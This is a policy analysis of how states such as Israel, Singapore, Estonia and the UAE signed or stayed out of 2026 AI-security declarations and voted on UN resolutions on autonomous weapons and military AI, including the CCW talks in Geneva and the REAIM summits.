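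The declaration also sets no trade limits of its own, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that it imposes no immediate restrictions. The signatories do call for stronger enforcement of their existing national policies, so the pressure on a company would come through its own country's law. A Singaporean firm that wanted to sell servers to a Chinese customer on 16 November faced the same American and Singaporean rules as two days earlier.

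The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Bean supports the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but found few tangible results after its second summit, and mentions critics who call it unfocused and too centred on the United States.

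### Who signed, and why the others did not

| Text | Legal force | Israel | Singapore | Estonia | Finland | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Treaty; binds those that ratify, once in force | Signed, not ratified | Not yet eligible | Through the EU | Through the EU | Not yet eligible |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Political declaration | No; no known reason | Signed | Signed | Signed; launched it with Norway | Signed |
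| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Political declaration | No; no known reason | No; no known reason | No; no known reason | Signed | No; no known reason |
| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | Political declaration | Signed | Signed | No; observer in Pax Silica | No; joined Pax Silica after the first ten | Signed |

None of the five is known to have publicly refused to sign any of these texts. The gaps in the San Francisco row probably come from the meeting's format. The State Department called it a "Founders Retreat", and the ten signatories seem to be the first ten countries to join Pax Silica. The UAE was the ninth, according to Varghese's *Major move*, and India was due to follow a month later. Finland joined after India but before Norway, which became the fifteenth member in May 2026. The organisers presumably did not ask Finland to sign, and Estonia is not a full member.

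The Paris row is harder to explain. There is no public list of the governments France invited. Singapore and Estonia had endorsed the Call less than two months earlier, so they are unlikely to have objected to the aims of the milder Paris text. They may not have been invited, may have had no leader free to travel, or may have disliked a particular clause. Singapore's absence is the most surprising because the Paris signatories want to work through the international network of safety institutes, and Singapore is a member.

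Israel has still not endorsed the Call, though any leader may do so without an invitation. It may have followed the United States, which also stayed out. But Australia, another close American partner, signed, even though it has a mutual-defence treaty with the United States and Israel does not. Hostility to testing in general is not a convincing explanation, because Israel had accepted a clause on testing before first use when it signed the Council of Europe's convention.

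### Why Singapore and the UAE could sign both

Of the ten countries that signed in San Francisco, only Australia, Singapore and the UAE had also signed the Call. The two texts, a pact to protect American-led supply chains and a call for mandatory testing, may look like the products of rival camps. A flattering interpretation is that Singapore and the UAE were bridging the two groups. They may also have wanted to stay on good terms with both sides in case one let them down, or have signed both texts because neither required much of them.

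If these states had bridged the two groups, there should be some sign that they carried an idea from one to the other or brought the groups' members together. A state trying to bridge from the Call would have tried to add provisions on testing models for dangerous behaviour to the San Francisco text, but the published accounts of that text contain nothing on such testing. The text's security provisions cover theft, sabotage and leaks.

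The two groups overlap more than the San Francisco list suggests, so Singapore did not have much of a gap to bridge. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Pax Silica's members as of June 2026, which already included eight of the Call's 20 countries, among them Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and both of the countries that launched the Call. Norway had joined in May, and The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) shows that its main contribution was to be critical minerals. The European Commission signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in June and the Call in September.

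Signing these two texts is not hedging in the usual sense of spreading risk between the United States and China, since China signed neither and American officials wrote the agenda for one. There is a weaker case that the Call protects its signatories from depending entirely on American companies for information about American models. Shared incident reports and trusted evaluation would reduce that dependence a little, if they ever came about.

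Both texts also address access to technology. In the Call, the leaders warn against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. The San Francisco signatories stress mutually beneficial access to new technology. These aims do not conflict, and a government that needs foreign chips and models has reason to want both.

The UAE's main interest is in chips. It has cheap energy, plenty of land and very large state funds, and it wants to become a hub for AI data centres, but it can't make the processors. The US government worries that chips or know-how will leak from the UAE to China, and the UAE offers some reassurance by signing a text against unauthorised transfers. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* presents the country as helping to shape a "trusted and inclusive" global AI system. Its foreign minister's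 signature on the Call supports the same image and requires little of the UAE.

The UAE and Singapore also have money to invest, which Washington wants. Bean names the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala and Singapore's state investor Temasek, along with Japan's SoftBank, as possible sources of money for Pax Silica. If Mubadala and Temasek invest heavily, their governments might gain real influence over what the group builds. So far there have been few firm announcements of investment.

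Signing the Call had almost no adverse consequences for states, while signing the San Francisco Declaration had some, though apparently minor ones. The declaration doesn't name China, but *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the ten signatories of forming an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. This matters more to Singapore, which trades heavily with China and tries not to take sides, than to Australia. No Chinese retaliation against Singapore over the declaration has come to light. Some Western governments have also had doubts. France described Pax Silica as "colonisation", according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*.

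Singapore gained little from joining Pax Silica, at least at first. Ang (2025), in *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, described the founding members as Washington's most trusted partners in AI. But membership did not exempt Singapore from the new American licence rule for chips, which took effect four days after the San Francisco signing.

On this evidence, signing both texts is better described as "nearly costless" than as bridging or hedging. That could change if the working group on innovation policy recommended that members avoid mandatory testing before release. Singapore and the UAE would then have to oppose the recommendation or explain why they had asked for such testing in September. Estonia would have a similar problem because it signed both the June statement against strict regulation and the Call. A government can support all of these texts until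 someone tries to turn one into law.

### Iceland and the military-training explanation

If technical military service made states more active in governing frontier AI, those that have it should be more likely to sign safety texts. The Call's launch list allows a crude test. By a rough count, ten of its 20 countries have conscription: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, Turkey and the UAE.

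Half of the 20 countries have conscription, which is a high share, since perhaps a third of countries worldwide do. But Norway and Finland seem to have recruited many of their neighbours. Six of the 20 are Nordic or Baltic, and five of those six have conscription, mainly because they are close to Russia. Five of the other 14 conscript, about what one would expect by chance.

Iceland is the only Nordic signatory without conscription. It has a coast guard but no standing army, so it can't have a military talent pipeline. Its prime minister, Kristrún Frostadóttir, still signed the Call, and Iceland signed the Council of Europe's convention the day it opened for signature. Iceland has therefore signed two of the four texts, as many as Israel, which has military talent pipelines in Talpiot and Unit 8200.

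Neither Israel nor South Korea, which copied Israel's Talpiot military training program, signed the Call in Paris. Of the nine governments that did, only Finland and Norway have conscription. Technical military training is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for signing a safety declaration. Membership of a regional network better predicts which states signed the Call.

Signing an agreement is a poor measure of influence, so the explanation might still hold for the countries that write the texts. Finland and Norway both have conscription, but Finland had very few cyber conscripts at the last count. Nothing in the public record connects them or Norway's cyber conscripts to the Call, which came from the offices of a president and a prime minister.

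The San Francisco Declaration gives the explanation more support. Half of its ten signatories have conscription, and one of them, Israel, cited its military experience as a qualification. Erez Askal, the head of Israel's AI directorate, said in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) that Israel brought "operational and technological experience in the fields of defense and cyber" to the group. He expected this to give Israel a leading role in protecting computing centres, energy supplies and supply chains.

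This is plausible, because the work of Unit 8200's veterans is closer to guarding a data centre against hackers than to judging whether a frontier model would deceive its developers. However, Askal was promoting his own government's decision, and neither Israel nor the United States has identified a clause that Israeli experts contributed. The working groups will be a better test if their members publish what each country proposed.

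## Votes on autonomous weapons and military AI

Governments seldom have to explain why they stay out of a declaration, but a recorded vote in the UN General Assembly lists each country's choice. The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023 and took up military AI more broadly in 2024. Its resolutions on these subjects are non-binding recommendations. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all 193 members, votes on a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on it again in December.

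### Three voting records

The 2023 results in the table come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), and the 2024 results come from its records for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024). The 2025 results come from the UN press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, which names the states that voted no and, for two of the three resolutions, those that abstained. "Yes or absent" means a state is on neither list. The last column shows how many of the states that voted yes would have had to vote no to deny the resolution a simple majority.

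| Resolution | Yes / no / abstained | Israel | Singapore | Estonia | Switches needed to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 152 / 4 / 11 | Abstained | Yes | Yes | 74 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 / 3 / 15 | Abstained | Yes | Abstained | 82 |
| Military AI, 2024 | 159 / 2 / 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 79 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 / 6 / 7 | No | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | 79 |
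| Military AI, 2025 | 167 / 5 / 5 | No | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | 81 |
| AI in nuclear command systems, 2025 | 118 / 9 / 44 | No | Not against | Not against | 55 |

In 2026 the UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons again had wide support, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That total doesn't show how Israel, Singapore and Estonia voted.

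In 2025 Israel voted no on autonomous weapons, after abstaining twice, and no on military AI, after previously voting yes. The United States went from yes to no on both subjects the same year. In September 2025 a White House adviser had told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI. The timing suggests that Israel either followed the United States or felt freer to object once the United States did.

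Israel's own explanation is harder to find. Israel spoke before the First Committee voted on 6 November 2025, but UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025) shows that it criticised a paragraph in a resolution on disarmament and development and didn't mention AI. The other opponents' reasons are a poor guide to Israel's. Russia complained that the military AI text promoted "an exclusively Western approach", which is unlikely to have been Israel's objection.

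Estonia's abstention in 2024 is more surprising. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained, while the other 22 EU members voted yes. Ukraine also abstained. The United States, Britain and Finland voted yes, so membership of the EU and NATO did not determine Estonia's vote. Estonia therefore met half of the swing-vote test, but its vote could not have changed the outcome, because the resolution passed by 166 votes to 3.

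Estonia and the states that abstained with it are all close to Russia, which may explain their votes. Countries that expect to fight a larger army may not want to limit a weapon that could make up for a shortage of soldiers. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel land mines. But Finland left it too, and had voted yes on the autonomous weapons resolution.

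The choice of forum is another possible reason for the 2024 abstentions. That year's resolution led to consultations in New York in May 2025, and some governments feared that these would compete with the established talks in Geneva. The 2025 resolution called for the Geneva talks to finish their work, and Estonia did not abstain on it, though Poland still did. If Estonia had asked for this change and the sponsors had agreed in order to win its vote, that would count as influence over the text, but there is no public evidence of such a bargain.

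Singapore has the steadiest record and is a reliable supporter rather than a swing vote. It voted yes on all three resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and did not oppose or abstain on the two successors in 2025.

### Human control and human judgment

Almost every government says that people should remain in charge of weapons. They disagree about when a person has to decide.

Suppose an army launches a drone that searches an area for enemy radars and dives into the first one it finds. An officer chose the area, the time and the type of target, but nobody approved the strike itself. Someone who requires human control over each attack would object to this weapon, while someone who requires only appropriate human judgment could accept it because the officer exercised judgment before the launch.

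Israel has long preferred to speak of human judgment in Geneva. It argues that people exercise this judgment throughout a weapon's life, from design to use, and that the existing laws of war are sufficient. It also argues that greater autonomy can make attacks more precise. These positions suit Israel as an exporter of the Harpy, which works much like the drone in the example. The army says a person decides at a later stage with the Gospel, its system for recommending targets in Gaza, than with the Harpy, so Israel doesn't apply the same model of control to everything it uses.

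Estonia and Finland submitted a joint paper to the Geneva talks in 2018, in which they treated autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on the task. A vehicle might steer itself, for example, while a person controls its gun. Milrem's robots fit this description. The approach avoids banning a whole machine because one of its functions is automatic, but governments still have to argue about how much human control each function needs.

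In 2021, Singapore's defence ministry adopted the principles that military AI should be responsible, safe, reliable and robust. They also apply outside weapons, so a program that predicts when a helicopter needs repairs must be reliable, and someone must answer for its mistakes. The principles are less specific about whether a person must approve each attack, the question that divides governments in Geneva.

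A government that votes against a resolution on human control may still want people to make the decisions. The 2025 resolution on nuclear weapons called for people to keep control of command systems that include AI. France, Britain and the United States voted against it, although all three had committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained (RSIS, 2026). They were probably unwilling to let the Assembly set conditions for their arsenals, and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, may have had the same reason.

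### How often one vote decides

A state's vote decides a simple majority only if the other votes are tied. If all 193 UN members vote, the other 192 must split 96 to 96.

If each of the 192 states independently votes yes with probability one half, the chance of a tie is about 5.8%. This is the number of ways to choose 96 states from 192, multiplied by (½)¹⁹².

If each state instead votes yes with probability 0.9, the expected result is 173 votes to 19. A tie would require 96 votes against, about five times as many. The chance of that is the same number of combinations multiplied by 0.9⁹⁶ × 0.1⁹⁶, or about 10⁻⁴⁴, so a single government's vote would almost certainly not decide the result.

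Someone who had no idea how popular a resolution was might treat every probability of a yes vote, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Every number of yes votes from 0 to 192 would then be equally likely, and the chance of exactly 96 would be 1 in 193, or about 0.5%. The answer therefore depends much more on how evenly divided the Assembly is than on how many members it has.

These calculations assume that everyone votes, nobody abstains, and each government decides alone. None of this is true in practice. In 2023 the resolution on autonomous weapons won 164 votes in the First Committee, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, but only 152 in the full Assembly. Support had probably not fallen much, since the Assembly voted three days before Christmas and 26 members did not vote. The following year it voted on 2 December, and only nine did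 not vote.

The assumption that countries vote independently is more of a problem. EU governments often coordinate, and many others consult their regional groups, so countries tend to vote in blocs. A country that can bring its group with it has far more influence than its own vote gives it.

The Assembly's actual majority rule also differs from the one in the calculation. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly decides "important questions" by two-thirds of the members present and voting, and other questions by a simple majority. Abstentions don't count as votes. The Charter lists recommendations on international peace and security as important questions, so one could argue that some of these resolutions needed two-thirds. They would all have passed under either rule. Even the nuclear resolution, which had the weakest support in the table, won 118 of 127 votes, or 93%. It would have missed two-thirds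 only if at least 34 of its supporters had voted no.

A vote on civilian AI was much closer. On 25 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Committees decide by simple majority, and a tied proposal fails, so eleven supporters could have defeated the draft by changing sides. No single state decided this vote either, but a persuasive small state could hope to change eleven votes. Singapore convenes a forum with 108 members, so it would at least know whom to approach.

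### Geneva, where every party can object

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, which means a proposal passes if no party formally objects.

In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of experts to draw up elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised its draft, the rolling text, between sessions. By September 2026, 76 states supported starting negotiations on the basis of this text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were among the convention's 128 parties, which would have been enough to start negotiations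 in a forum that decides by majority vote.

Israel and Singapore were among the 26 states that spoke at least five times in the March 2026 session, according to Automated Decision Research, but Estonia was not. Of the 26, 13 supported a binding agreement, eight opposed one and five had not declared a position. South Korea spoke at least ten times in the final session. Speaking often may reflect a strong interest in the wording, but it doesn't show whether anyone accepted the speaker's proposals.

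The experts' group had one success, a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced on 5 September 2026 that 128 countries had agreed on it, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Any treaty would need a definition, and states can agree on one even if they disagree about a ban.

The parties then had to decide what to do with the text at their review conference in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Neither Singapore nor Estonia sponsored the proposal. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

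The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The parties will "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 and have left open whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Guterres had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin in 2026.

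This is the best-documented case of one of the three states helping to weaken a text on military AI, but it does not show that Israel changed the outcome. ABC News reports that campaigners mainly blamed Russia, and does not mention Israel among the obstructing powers. If Israel had dropped its objection, Russia or the United States could still have blocked binding rules. Israel's 2025 votes had also made its stance predictable, so it was not a swing state in the sense of being undecided.

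A third objection adds little under consensus because one party's decision changes the outcome only if all the other 127 accept the text. The table compares this with a simple majority vote among 193 states, again assuming that governments decide independently.

| Chance that each other state agrees | Chance of deciding a majority vote | Chance of deciding a consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8% | About 6 × 10⁻³⁹ |
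| 90% | About 10⁻⁴⁴ | About 1.5 in a million |
| 99% | About 10⁻¹³⁶ | 28% |

A single state has the most influence in a consensus forum when nearly all the others agree, whereas in a majority vote it matters most when the others are evenly divided. A small state could therefore have great power over a text that the United States, Russia and China had already accepted, but talks on autonomous weapons have not reached that point.

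Even where decisions require consensus, objectors cannot always stop a treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. In the 1990s, supporters of a land-mine ban also left the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva and negotiated a stronger treaty elsewhere. However, objectors usually stay out of treaties made this way. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out several of the countries that make them.

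### The REAIM summits and the American declaration

Governments have also discussed military AI outside the UN, mainly at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023. More than 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. Israel attended but did not sign.

The second summit was held in Seoul in September 2024, with Singapore among the co-hosts. About 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action", which included keeping people involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. Singapore and Estonia supported it, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did. The summits' texts had become more detailed, which may have made them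 harder to sign, but American policy had also changed.

The United States launched its own political declaration on military AI at the first summit. Governments that endorse it say they will test military AI systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each military applies these commitments to itself, and nobody inspects the result. Estonia and Singapore endorsed the declaration, while Israel's position is less clear.

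The REAIM summits had more effect through the UN. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain* traces the 2024 resolution on military AI to the first two. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the resolution, which was the General Assembly's first on the subject, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The follow-up had 63 co-sponsors by November 2025 and added three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026, which the Dutch delegate described as part of a "gradual step by step approach".

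South Korea and the Netherlands have acted as norm entrepreneurs by building their own platform, finding supporters and then moving the idea to a forum with nearly universal membership. They do not yet meet the test for a norm-setter, because a resolution that encourages discussion is not a law or a testing routine.

Singapore played a smaller part on AI but a more impressive one on cyber security. At the First Committee meeting where Russia, Belarus and Iran criticised the Dutch and Korean draft on AI, Belarus said it fully supported Singapore's draft on the results of the UN cyber talks, and Cuba said it had joined the consensus on Singapore's draft. Singapore had chaired those talks for four years and could win support from governments that distrusted a Western-led text on AI.

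Singapore's task was easier in one respect, because the delegations had already agreed on the final report that the draft welcomed. There is no such report on military AI. Still, if the large powers ever want a chair for difficult talks on AI, Singapore's cyber record qualifies it better than any of its votes.

### What weapons votes say about frontier AI

These votes don't measure how seriously a government takes the safety of frontier models. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain", and companies develop frontier models mainly for civilian customers. An army may rent one to translate documents, but a resolution on the army's behaviour doesn't specify what the developer should test before release.

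Many autonomous weapons, including the Harpy, don't need a frontier model, so rules on testing frontier models would do little to stop a drone from choosing its own target. Even a perfect treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't stop a company from releasing a model that helps people break into power stations.

Different parts of a government also handle military and civilian AI. Defence ministries worry about losing a useful weapon or accepting limits that an enemy would ignore. A digital ministry is more likely to worry about access to foreign models and keeping investors happy. A country can therefore be cautious about one kind of rule and enthusiastic about the other without contradicting itself.

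A state's 2024 vote on autonomous weapons was a poor predictor of whether it signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in autumn 2026. Estonia, Latvia and Turkey abstained but signed the Call, while the United States, Britain, France and Japan voted yes but did not sign. In Israel and Singapore, doubts about weapons rules do go with doubts about frontier AI rules, but two cases are weak evidence of a pattern.

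Votes on civilian AI are more relevant, but they can be hard to interpret. In November 2026, a draft on non-military AI passed by 79 votes to 57. The EU joined the United States in objecting to it, although the EU has some of the strictest binding rules on general-purpose models anywhere. EconoTimes describes the dispute as one over the UN's role, so a government could have voted no because it wanted strong rules made elsewhere. If Estonia sided with its EU partners, it voted against a UN text on governing AI while the EU's AI Act applied at home.
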